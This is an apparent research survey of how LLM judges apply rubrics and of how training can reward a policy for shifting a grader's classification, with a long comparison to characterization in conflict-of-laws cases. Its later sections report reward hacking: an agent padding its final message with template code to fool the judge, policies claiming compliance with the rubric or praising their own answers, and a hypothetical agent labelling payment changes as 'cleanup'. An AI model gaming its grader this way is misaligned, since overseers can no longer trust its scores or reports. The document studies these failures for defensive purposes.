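All of this assumes that the grader uses the criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations, with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had another model reverse the meaning of one criterion for each. The answers stayed the same, so the pass or fail verdict should have reversed too. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

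A grader might label the task first, as RM-R1 does, and choose suitable criteria. But a correct label is of little use if the grader would have given the same verdict under very different criteria.

But these figures probably overstate how often the judge ignored the criterion. It failed the answer under both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of LLaMA's, and some of those verdicts may have been right. For example, an answer that never mentions emergency care fails both "Recommends emergency care" and "advises against emergency care", even though the two have opposite meanings. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the rewritten criteria to confirm that the meaning was reversed, but that does not rule out this problem.

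The judge also made errors when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. It was given pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and judged both correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In another 17.8%, it got both wrong. Its weakness was therefore in matching answers to criteria generally, not only in detecting a changed standard.

Other graders also fall back on a built-in standard for good answers. Pitis and colleagues told graders to rate poor answers higher, which should have reversed most preferences. On questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original human preference 69.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports a similar weakness in conventional reward models, which can predict the preferences they learned in training very well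 but often adapt poorly to principles stated in words.

Newer judges respond much more to a change of standard. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether AI agents' recorded actions were safe under a set of written rules (the "policy" of the title). They tested four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing strict rules with lenient ones changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

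Those rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Weng, Feng and Xie sampled 300 records from the collection used for this test, and half of them were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the whole collection. They defined a case as ambiguous when its strict and lenient human labels differed, so the choice of rules should matter most in these cases.

Rewriting the rules without altering their meaning also changed some of the same judges' verdicts. The share that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than when the same prompt was run again. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start changed the most verdicts. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after such rewrites than on repeated runs.

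*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found a related effect in rubrics with numbered levels. Reversing the numbers while keeping each level's description should not change the judgment once the scores are converted back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the originals no better than two identical runs agreed with each other. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest drop in agreement on three benchmarks. Two systems that assign a task to the same category could therefore grade it differently if they word or number the same standard differently.

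### When the rubric does not determine a winner

Even a judge that follows its rubric perfectly may be unable to choose between answers, because many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. A verdict follows from the rubric only if the same answer wins under every set of weights the rubric allows.

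One of their examples is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Take just two of the example's four criteria, mentioning the cost and using at most 12 words. A meets only the cost criterion, and B meets only the length limit. If cost has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the gap between their scores is

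A − B = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

A wins if the weight w is above 0.5, and B wins if it is below. The rubric therefore determines a winner only if every weight it allows is on the same side of 0.5.

| Weight allowed for cost | Gap between A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.2 to +0.8 | A wins |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.8 to −0.2 | B wins |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.4 to +0.4 | Undetermined |

With more criteria, a computer can find the smallest and largest possible gaps by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. If the rubric's only rule about weights is that every criterion must count for something, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

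Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge picks a winner in an undetermined case without stating the extra assumption behind its choice. They tested six open models on 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion. They gave the models the correct result for each of five criteria, so the models did not have to read the answers. They told the models not to weight the criteria or take a majority vote, and to mark conflicts as undetermined.

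All six models were right whenever one answer was better overall or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some choices changed when Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, that answer had won on more criteria, which matches the majority vote that the instructions had prohibited.

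Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated these errors. In a related test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a priority that the rubric omits. Pan and colleagues gave a much stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, the full text of answers with conflicting strengths. When they told it to leave conflicts undecided, it did so in all 400 judgments. When they did not specify how to handle trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption it had used. The model had assessed every criterion correctly in 153 of the 176, so misreading was rarely the cause. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

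A task category can supply the missing priorities explicitly, as when a system triples the weight of creativity for creative tasks. Otherwise, the judge must set the priorities itself or, in routing designs that allow it, decline to name a winner.

### How often the weights matter

The winner of a comparison often doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated two models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. In 78.0% of the comparisons, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so it would have won under any positive weights. Among those cases where the person had an overall choice, they chose the other model less than 1% of the time.

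Changing the weights could therefore affect at most about a fifth of these comparisons. The true share may be higher in other settings, because people who like one answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion. The figure also covers only these four criteria, and a different task category may bring in different ones.

Some conflicts can be resolved without fixing exact weights. If each of the four criteria may have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, any three always outweigh the fourth, because their weights total at least 0.6. This rule settled another 756 comparisons, but less reliably, contradicting the person's overall choice in 3.9% of them. If the criterion for trust, ethics and safety may instead have a weight of up to 0.55, the other three may total as little as 0.45. The weight ranges then no longer determine a winner in the 238 comparisons where that criterion alone opposed the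 other three, and labeling a task "high-risk" could change the result there.

Even when people agree on the category, rubric and rule for conflicts, the verdict may depend heavily on who scores the answers. This can matter more than how the rubric combines the scores. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people scored each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the rule that a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three people's scores, the result contradicted that preference in 28.8%.

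### Choosing which criteria to keep

A category label narrows the possible criteria, but a person or a program still has to choose among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this choice in due diligence, the investigation of a company's contracts and records before a deal. Their system read the instructions and documents for four test tasks and proposed 336 to 478 criteria for each. The proposed criteria covered 87.6% of those in rubrics written by senior practitioners.

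A rubric with hundreds of criteria is impractical, so the system ranked the criteria without seeing the experts' rubrics. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. Choosing 60 with the experts' rubrics in view covered 87.6%, as much as the whole pool. Karkehabadi and colleagues call this 52.7-point difference the *coverage-selection gap*. For these tasks, the model could generate most of the right criteria but could not reliably select them.

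The ranking method was partly responsible. It scored each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool, so requirements that the model repeated in slightly different words rank high, and an important check that appears only once ranks low. A better method might recover much of the loss, but two attempts to have a language model remove unnecessary criteria made the overall match with the experts' rubrics worse. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the same model generated the criteria and determined which ones matched, and no person checked the results.

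Poor selection may also explain some of the difference Zhang and colleagues found between human and model-written rubrics. Most of their human rubrics had only four to six items, so a model could identify the right requirement and still leave it out in favor of a less important one.

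## How courts classify a dispute before choosing the law

When a dispute touches more than one state or country, a court has to decide whose law governs it. Lawyers call the rules for this choice the *conflict of laws*. In the traditional method, the court first classifies the issue, for example as tort or contract, which is called *characterization*. Each category has a *connecting factor*, a fact that ties the issue to a place, such as where the injury happened or where the parties made their contract. The court then applies the law of that place.

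For much of the twentieth century, American courts used a short list of connecting factors. The first *Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of the rules published in 1934, assigned every tort issue to the law of the place of injury and a contract's validity to the law of the place where the parties made it. Courts applied their own state's law to procedure and the law of the couple's *domicile*, or permanent home, to most effects of marriage. A judge following these rules chose a state before considering what its law would do to the parties. The law professor David Cavers called this a "blind-fold" process, as Reese (1980) recounts in *American Trends in Private International Law*.

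### Four labels for car accidents

In the 1920s, a Connecticut statute made anyone who rented out a car liable for damage caused by its operation. A Hartford company rented a car to a man named Sack, who stopped it on a main road in Massachusetts in poor visibility, with no tail light. Another driver ran into it and injured Sack's passenger, Levy. Massachusetts had no such statute, so under its law Levy would have had to prove that the company negligently rented out a defective car.

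In *Levy v. Daniels' U-Drive Auto Renting Co., Inc.* (1928), Chief Justice Wheeler conceded that if the claim was a tort claim, Massachusetts law applied and the company would win. But the Connecticut court classified it as a contract claim, reasoning that a Connecticut statute made the company's liability a term of every car-hire contract made in the state. Levy could enforce that term, the court held, because the contract was for the benefit of every member of the public.

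The contract label fit poorly, since Levy had made no contract with the company and its liability depended on Sack's bad driving. Wheeler also explained that the legislature wanted to give rental companies a reason to choose careful drivers. That purpose applies to a company renting cars in Hartford wherever the crash happens, so it is a better argument for using Connecticut law than the contract label. However, the traditional rules did not allow for such an argument, and Wheeler used it instead to show that the statute was valid.

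In *Grant v. McAuliffe*, a California court had to decide whether Arizona or California law governed a claim over a car crash. Two cars had collided in Arizona in 1949, and one of the drivers died 19 days later. The three men in the other car sued his estate in California, where all four had lived. Under Arizona law, their claim ended because he died before they sued, but under California law it survived. Justice Traynor (1953), writing for four of the seven judges, applied California law because he classified whether a claim survives a death as a matter of procedure, and more basically of administering the dead person's estate.

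Three years earlier, the same court had called the same survival statutes "substantive" (the opposite of procedural) when it decided that they did not apply retroactively. Traynor answered that the right label depends on the problem the court is solving. Justice Schauer objected in dissent that this would let the majority choose rules by its "untrammeled whimsy". Traynor had a point, because whether a new statute should apply to past events is a different question from which state's law should govern an estate. But Schauer was right that this approach has a drawback, because a lawyer cannot use the word "procedure" to predict the next case if its meaning varies with the problem.

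In *Buckeye v. Buckeye* (1931), a Wisconsin court had to decide whether the loss of a claim through marriage was a matter of marriage law or tort law. A Wisconsin woman sued a driver over injuries she had suffered as his passenger in Illinois, and the two married before the trial. The marriage ended her claim under Illinois law, which counted husband and wife as one person, whereas Wisconsin law let her keep her separate legal identity. She argued that losing the claim was an effect of marriage, so Wisconsin law should govern. Justice Wickhem agreed that the law of the home state governed most effects of marriage, but he classified the loss of the claim as part of the tort, because Illinois law had created the driver's liability and so could also end it.

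In 1958 the court classified the immunity differently. A Wisconsin wife had sued over an accident in Illinois, and the court decided that the Illinois immunity removed only her remedy in Illinois courts, not her underlying right (Frisch, 1959, *Conflict of Laws*), so she could sue in Wisconsin. The judges soon doubted their reading of Illinois law and agreed to rehear the case.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court settled the matter in *Haumschild v. Continental Casualty Co* (1959), a case about a Wisconsin couple and an accident in California, where a wife could not sue her husband. Justice Currie classified the immunity as family law and applied Wisconsin law, which allowed the suit. He argued that modern statutes had ended the idea that spouses were one person, so the only remaining reason for the immunity was to prevent family discord. Family discord is mainly the concern of the state where the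 family lives. The court overruled *Buckeye* and five later cases. By Currie's count, the new rule would have produced immunity in two of those six cases.

The new family-law label soon defeated a claim. *Haynie v. Hanson* arose from a two-car accident in Wisconsin involving a married couple from Illinois. The defendants tried to hold the husband and his insurer liable for the wife's injuries, as Wisconsin law would have allowed. Justice Gordon (1962) refused to abandon the label, so Illinois law applied and the husband was immune.

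In each of these cases, another plausible label would have reversed the result:

| Case | Label chosen | Law applied | Result | Label rejected | Law it led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levy*, 1928 | Contract | Connecticut | Claim allowed | Tort | Massachusetts |
| *Buckeye*, 1931 | Tort | Illinois | Claim barred | Marriage | Wisconsin |
| *Grant*, 1953 | Procedure | California | Claim allowed | Substance | Arizona |
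| *Haumschild*, 1959 | Family | Wisconsin | Claim allowed | Tort | California |
| *Haynie*, 1962 | Family | Illinois | Claim barred | Tort | Wisconsin |

### Labels as escape devices

Critics came to call such relabeling an *escape device*, a way for a court to avoid a rule it disliked without admitting it. In *A Suggested Approach to Choice-of-Law* (1989), Willis Reese, who led the drafting of the second *Restatement*, argued that courts had avoided the place-of-injury rule by classifying the issue as contract in *Levy*, family law in *Haumschild* and procedure in *Grant*. He thought the practice inevitably caused confusion, because the opinions rarely, if ever, gave the court's reasons for departing from the usual rule.

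The charge fits *Levy* best. In *Haumschild*, the court explained the policy behind its new label, named the cases it was overruling and answered the objection that other states still followed the old rule. It also kept the label in *Haynie*, even though that meant applying another state's law and protecting a husband from liability, so it cared about more than letting injured people recover.

A later case shows why the suspicion lasted. Leflar's *Choice of Law* (1977) describes a dispute over a Missouri woman's insurance policy, which covered whatever she was "legally entitled" to recover from an uninsured driver. She died after a crash in Iowa, where a passenger riding free could not recover for ordinary negligence. Two Missouri judges classified the question as tort and applied Iowa law, so the insurer owed nothing. The third would have classified it as the interpretation of a Missouri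 contract, and the insurer would have had to pay. Leflar called this use of characterization a "gimmick" for reaching the law the judge thought better.

*More questions on characterization*, a law-school teaching note, replies to the critics that no court can apply a rule about torts without deciding what counts as a tort. It adds that one label may not be enough, and discusses a dam on land in Louisiana that flooded land in Arkansas. A court first has to decide whether the dispute is about tort or property. If it chooses property, the law of the place where the land lies should govern, but the dispute involves land in both states. The court must then decide whether the dispute concerns the right to drain the Arkansas land or the right to build on the Louisiana land. Lawyers call this further step *secondary characterization*.

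Better rules would not remove the problem, because even Reese, who favored rules, accepted that judges would still have to interpret their words to decide which issues they covered. The stronger complaint is therefore about judges who hide their reasons for a classification or choose it to suit one party.

### Whose categories the court uses

Two legal systems may classify the same issue differently. When *Haumschild* was decided, California courts already treated immunity between family members as a matter of family status, while Wisconsin's old cases treated it as tort. Justice Fairchild, who agreed with the result, thought this difference meant the court did not need to overrule those cases. Wisconsin's rule required the court to apply California tort law, but California tort law had no rule about immunity. California courts decided that question under the law of the couple's home state,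 Wisconsin.

Justice Currie replied that this would start an endless circle, because Wisconsin's old rule pointed to California, California's rule pointed back to Wisconsin, and Wisconsin's rule would point to California again. Lawyers call this reference back *renvoi*, and most American authorities rejected it. Fairchild's argument was a little different, because he asked what California tort law contained, not which state's law a California court would choose. Still, both judges had to decide whether a court that borrows another state's law also borrows that state's categories.

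Courts usually classify a dispute using their own categories, but a treaty can require shared ones, as it did in *Raiffeisen v. Five Star*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001. An Austrian bank had lent money for a ship and taken rights over the ship's insurance as security. After a collision, the owners of the other vessel obtained a court order in France against the French insurer. The bank would win if the dispute was about contract, because English law governed the insurance policy, but the other vessel's owners would win if it was about property, because French law would then apply.

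The court classified the issue as contractual, relying on a European convention that covered the relationship between an insurer and someone who had taken over rights under its policy. Because several countries shared the convention, the judges gave "contractual" a meaning independent of English law. Lord Justice Mance added that legal categories are man-made and have no value except in helping courts find the most appropriate law. In his view, a court may redefine a category or create a new one, and applying categories without regard to the consequences would defeat their purpose.

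Mance's approach allows a court to correct a bad category. As he acknowledged, it also makes the method's three steps partly circular, because the judge may need to consider which law is appropriate before choosing the category. This is hard to distinguish from the practice the American critics attacked, unless the judge explains why the law is appropriate for disputes of that type and not only for the winning party.

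### The claim, the issue or the rule

Courts also have to decide what they are classifying. In *Macmillan v. Bishopsgate* (1995), Macmillan sued lenders to get back its shares. Robert Maxwell, the businessman who controlled Macmillan, had arranged for the shares to be used as security for loans to his private businesses without the company's consent. The first trial took 117 days, according to Mummery (1997) in *MCC Proceeds Inc v. Lehman Brothers International (Europe)*, a later case about the same shares.

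Macmillan said its claim was for restitution, which means giving up a gain that one should not keep. English law would then apply, and Macmillan could argue that the lenders should have realized something was wrong. The lenders said the dispute was about title to shares in a New York company, which would make New York law apply. Under that law, they would win because they had not actually known of the wrongdoing.

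The Court of Appeal classified the question the parties disagreed about rather than the type of claim. Even if Macmillan's claim was for restitution, the dispute was over whether the lenders had acquired a better right to the shares. This was a property issue, and the law of the place where the shares were situated governed it. That is normally where the company is incorporated, as The Independent's *Case Summaries* (1995) noted. All three judges chose New York law but gave different reasons for treating the shares as situated in New York.

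Courts can also classify a rule. In the 1958 Wisconsin case, the judges asked whether the Illinois immunity rule removed a right or only a remedy. What a court classifies matters because one case can contain a tort claim, a family issue and a procedural rule, and each may lead to a different state's law. A party can also have some influence over how its claim is described, but less over what the two sides actually disagree about.

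### Splitting a case issue by issue

A court that classifies individual issues can apply different laws to different parts of a case. Lawyers call this *dépeçage*, a French word for cutting into pieces. *Haumschild* is an example, because Justice Currie said the law of the place of injury would still govern tort claims in general. A Wisconsin court could therefore use California law to decide whether a husband had driven negligently, and Wisconsin law to decide whether his wife could sue him.

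In a 1977 Arkansas case that Leflar describes, applying different states' laws to different issues made a large difference. An Arkansas man was driving in the left lane of an icy Missouri highway, against a Missouri statute, when a truck hit his car from behind. The Arkansas court used Missouri's traffic rules to decide whether each driver had been negligent, but used Arkansas law to decide how the man's own negligence affected his claim. Any negligence on his part would have barred the claim under Missouri law, while Arkansas law only reduced his damages as long as he was less at fault than the trucker. If his losses were $100,000 and he was 20% at fault, for instance, he would get nothing under Missouri law and $80,000 under the court's approach.

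This division makes sense because everyone on a highway needs to follow the same traffic rules, while the home state has a stronger interest in how an injured resident is compensated. But splitting a case can produce a result that no single state's law would give. If Arkansas had no rule about which lane to use, its law alone might have given the man the full $100,000. A court that splits a case therefore needs to check that the rules it combines still make sense together.

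### Weighing each state's interests

Starting in the 1950s, American scholars proposed abandoning the categories. The most influential was Brainerd Currie, a law professor and not the judge in *Haumschild*. Reese describes Currie's method, known as *interest analysis*. The court identifies the purpose of each state's rule and asks whether applying the rule in the case would serve that purpose. If only one state's rule would serve its purpose, the court applies that rule. If both would, the court looks for a more restrained reading of each purpose that removes the conflict. If the conflict remains and the court's own state is one of the interested states, the court applies its own law.

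This method gives the same result in *Haumschild* without classifying the dispute. California's immunity was meant to prevent family discord, and California had little reason to protect a Wisconsin family's peace. Wisconsin's rule was meant to let an injured wife recover, and the wife in this case lived in Wisconsin. *Haynie* is harder because Illinois had an interest in an Illinois family, while Wisconsin might have had an interest in compensation for anyone hurt on its roads.

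The change made it easier for courts to give their real reasons. In another case Leflar describes, the highest court in Massachusetts let a Massachusetts wife sue her husband in 1976 over an accident in New York. The court said directly that New York had an interest in safe driving on its roads but none in regulating a Massachusetts marriage. Under the old rules, it would have had to express this reasoning through the label it gave the dispute.

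In *Characterization, Identification of the Problem Area and the Policy-Centered Conflict of Laws*, Sedler (1970) wanted courts to go further and build up the law case by case. A court would describe the facts and the conflicting rules, then ask whether there was a good reason to displace its own law, instead of asking which law governs torts. He also thought there was usually no point in choosing between laws that lead to the same result.

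The method depends on how well the court identifies each rule's purpose. Many states once had *guest statutes*, which limited a passenger's right to sue a driver who had given them a free ride. As Reese pointed out in 1989, such a statute might protect insurers against collusion between friends, or protect generous drivers against ungrateful guests. If the aim is to protect insurers, the important place may be where the insurer issued the policy; if it is to protect drivers, the important place may be where the driver and passenger live, or where the accident happened. Legislatures often left no record of which purpose they meant, so the court must classify the statute's purpose itself, and this choice can decide the case as the old labels did.

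In 1980 Reese gave an example of how easily a judge could decide that the plaintiff should win and then find a respectable reason to apply the law that allows it. Suppose someone acts carelessly in state X and injures a person in state Y, who sues there. If only Y's law allows recovery, the court can apply it because Y has an interest in compensating people hurt there. If only X's law allows recovery, the court can apply that instead because X has an interest in deterring careless conduct.

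Most of the courts' decisions in injury cases favored plaintiffs. Reese suspected that judges often chose the result and then cited whichever theories supported it. But he noted that the same pattern would appear if judges tended to apply their own state's law, because plaintiffs choose where to sue and prefer states with favorable law.

Leflar was less troubled by the flexibility. By 1977, many courts cited several of the new theories together, and he thought nearly all of them usually led to the same winner. The Wisconsin court had stopped relying on labels in 1965 and in 1967 adopted a list of considerations that Leflar had developed. He believed the court could have reached all its later results by other modern methods, and he saw this as a sign of stability. To Reese, the same agreement suggested that the theories did little to constrain judges. The results cannot settle this disagreement,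 because they would look the same whether the theories were guiding judges or judges were choosing theories to fit the results.

New York's experience gives clearer evidence of the cost. From 1963 its highest court used interest analysis to let New York passengers sue New York drivers over accidents in places with guest statutes. The judges disagreed about the reasoning, and one decision went the other way. By 1969 Chief Judge Fuld thought that it was time to return to a few rules, and in 1972 a majority adopted his proposals:

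- If the driver and passenger live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law applies.
- If they live in different states and the accident happens in one person's home state, that person can normally rely on the home state's law when it favors them.
- In other cases, the law of the place of the accident normally applies, unless another law would serve the purposes of the rules better without causing great uncertainty.

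Interest analysis was of little help in *Neumeier v. Kuehner*, the case that prompted the change. An Ontario resident riding with a New York driver had died in an accident in Ontario. Arguably, New York's rule protected New York passengers and Ontario's guest statute protected Ontario drivers and insurers, so neither purpose was clearly at stake. Under Fuld's third rule, Ontario law applied.

A court must still classify a dispute as a guest-statute case before using these rules. But their categories are much narrower than "tort", and they depend on what each state's law provides.

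Predictability suffered mainly in accident cases. Even there, according to Reese, courts nearly always judged conduct by the law of the place where both the conduct and the injury happened. Courts kept the old rules for land, inheritance and company affairs. Reese later explained that this difference was tolerable because people consult lawyers before they buy land or sign contracts, and so need to know which law will apply, but few people plan an accident.

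### Questions for a grader that classifies

A grader can label the whole request, the point on which two answers differ, or each criterion. The earlier request for a poem urging a father to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets is for creative writing, but the most important difference between the answers is medical. Labeling the request resembles Macmillan's argument about its claim. The Court of Appeal labeled the disputed point instead. A grader that did the same would include medical criteria, but it would have to read the answers to find that point.

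Graders, like courts, may also define the same category differently. RM-R1 and the system that Weng and colleagues built, for example, have different definitions of reasoning. If a developer used RM-R1's labels to choose among rubrics written for the other system, a request for a list of symptoms could be graded by criteria meant for multi-step problems, because both systems use the word "reasoning". The developer has to decide whose definition controls, as the judges did in *Haumschild*.

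A grader's choice of label can also depend on which answer the label would favor. RM-R1 processes both answers before it chooses a label, much as a judge knows which party each label would benefit. Mance's argument supports using results to improve a category, for example when a developer finds that it produces bad scores across many tasks, but it does not support choosing a label for one pair of answers to favor an answer already selected. A written explanation may not reveal the difference, since a judge or a grader can give the same reasons after choosing the winner. *Haynie* was a better test of the family-law label because the label now favored the other side. A developer can run a similar test by keeping the prompt fixed, changing which answer would win under the usual label, and checking whether the grader still chooses that label.

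## How training can reward a model for shifting the classification

When a grader reads an answer before choosing a standard, the model being trained can raise its score either by writing a better answer or by writing one that the grader will judge by a more generous standard. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces both.

### How the label enters the score

Suppose a grader has two standards, A and B. An answer scores r_A under A and r_B under B, and the classification step gives A a weight of p. With two categories, the two-stage formula becomes

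R = p · r_A + (1 − p) · r_B.

If the policy makes a small change to the answer, and Δ stands for the resulting change in each quantity, then

ΔR ≈ p · Δr_A + (1 − p) · Δr_B + (r_A − r_B) · Δp.

The parts containing Δr_A and Δr_B reward the policy for doing better under each standard. The part containing Δp, the *label term*, rewards it for moving the label toward whichever standard scores the answer higher. It does so even if the answer gets no better under either standard. (The formula is approximate because it leaves out products of two small changes.)

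The poem urging a father to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets scored 0.9 as creative writing and 0.2 as medical advice. With a weight of 0.7 on creative writing, its total was 0.69. If the policy adds a whimsical title and the weight on creative writing rises to 0.8, the total rises to 0.76, although the advice is just as dangerous.

The label term can also penalize an improvement. Suppose the policy instead adds a line telling the father to see his doctor first. This raises the medical score from 0.2 to 0.3, but it also makes the poem read more like advice, so the weight on creative writing falls to 0.6. The total drops to 0.66, so training would discourage the safer version.

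Under hard routing, p is either 0 or 1. A small edit usually doesn't change the label, but one that moves the answer across the boundary changes the score by the full difference between r_A and r_B, which is 0.7 for this poem. The policy can still shift gradually, because it writes many answers and training makes those graded under the more generous standard more common.

The label term is zero if both standards give the answer the same score, or if nothing the policy writes can affect the label. Weng and colleagues' system meets the second condition for a single question because it reads only the prompt, while RM-R1 fails it because it also reads the answers. A label based only on the prompt can still be wrong, and the policy will then learn the wrong priorities for that prompt, but it cannot make the mistake more common.

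### One generous label in a group of four

Group-relative training can strongly reinforce an answer just because the grader put it in a lenient category. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to the same prompt. The grader assigns one to a lenient category, where it scores 0.9, and the others to a strict category, where they score 0.5. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.173.

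Training usually rescales each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that answer.

| Labels | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One lenient, three strict | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The same, with a barely lenient category | 0.51, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
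| All strict | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All lenient | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If all four answers have the same label, they get the same score, so the standard deviation is zero. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), training programs normally set every advantage to zero in that case. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats such groups as a problem because the policy learns nothing from them. In this example the policy should learn nothing, since no answer is better than another.

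The lenient category needs to be only slightly more lenient. A score of 0.51 produces the same advantages as a score of 0.9 because the size of the gap cancels out. The size of Ling 2.0's brevity bonus canceled out in the same way when every answer was correct. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem in groups where every answer is wrong.

A small gap in scores matters much less when the answers differ in quality. If four answers deserve 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an extra 0.01 for the worst one changes its advantage only from −1.34 to −1.33. The incentive to shift the label will therefore probably grow late in training, when the policy's answers to a prompt have become similar. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.01 has only a tiny effect on the update.

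Training can teach a policy to shift the classification even if the policy has no concept of the categories and no intent to influence them. Suppose only the answer with the lenient label opened with "Let us derive". Training makes everything about that answer slightly more likely, including its opening. If the phrase tends to bring the lenient label, these increases add up over many prompts. If it has no regular connection to the label, it appears just as often in answers with negative advantages, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Random labeling errors therefore mostly add noise, but errors that depend on an answer's wording push the policy toward wording that gets the lenient label.

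### When the policy writes what the classifier reads

A label based only on the prompt works well for a single question, but an agent may work for hours and write plans, notes, file names and progress reports. Suppose a developer has a strict standard for changes to a payment system and a looser one for routine maintenance. An agent that fixes a billing program may describe its work as "cleanup" throughout. A classifier that later reads the record will find one line from the user and hundreds from the agent.

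In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's own text misled the judge during training. They trained the agent with the grader from Gaia2, a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps. The judge, a language model, decided whether the agent had succeeded, not which category its task belonged to. On search tasks, the agent had to send the user one final message. It learned to fill that message with increasingly complex template code, which contained no useful information but led the judge to pass it. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped this.

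Froger and colleagues also tested a simpler grader, in which a language model received all of the agent's actions and the criteria at once. On 450 runs labeled by people, only 53% of the runs this grader passed had succeeded, compared with 99% for their main grader, which matches each action to a reference and uses exact comparisons where it can. A classifier that reads a long record all at once may be similarly easy to mislead, although they did not test one.

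Policies can also learn to praise their own answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports how often this happened on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with checkable instructions. Before training, 10 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and one explicitly claimed to follow the instructions. After training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, 133 answers had such endings and 56 made the claim.

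The same policy broke 63% of the instructions about capitalization. Its accuracy rose by 12 points under a looser check, which also tests each answer with its first line, last line or bold and italic formatting removed, so much of the failure came from text the policy had added around the answer. Training with a different rubric-based reward, Rubric-RM, produced only 17 such endings and one explicit claim, so training with rubrics does not inevitably lead to this behavior.

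*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar change. During training, a policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric could no longer separate the answers in those groups, so any difference in reward had to come from something else, such as a penalty for length.

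A sentence such as "this is a purely creative piece" is easy for the policy to write, and it could influence a classification just as "this answer meets every requirement" influences a verdict. But these two experiments measured the effect of claims about compliance, so they do not show how much a claim about the type of piece would affect its classification.

In some designs, the policy helps to write the standard. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a single model that alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them, while a separate, fixed judge applies the rubrics. If the answers to a prompt vary but the rubric gives them nearly equal scores, the system saves the case to train the rubric writer. The policy's answers therefore affect which rubrics change. Each update to the policy also changes the rubric writer, because both use the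 same parameters. Training could therefore lead to easier standards for the policy, although a reward for rubrics that separate good answers from bad ones would counteract this.

### The theory of rigging

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is about agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given the history h of everything the agent has done and observed. In grading, the history is the prompt and the answer, the reward functions are the standards, and the learning process is the classification step.

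A process is *riggable* if what the agent does can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, the process is *unriggable*.

*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and that the history serves only as evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

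P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

A label that depends only on the prompt is uninfluenceable, as long as the policy did not write any of the prompt.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. The type of process depends on what the parents would say.

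| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with an even chance of either career | Uninfluenceable | None, since both would give the same answer |
| Each has an even chance of naming either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | It settles the career |

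When the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. The child is choosing the career with the higher reward, even though it looks as if it is learning which career is right.

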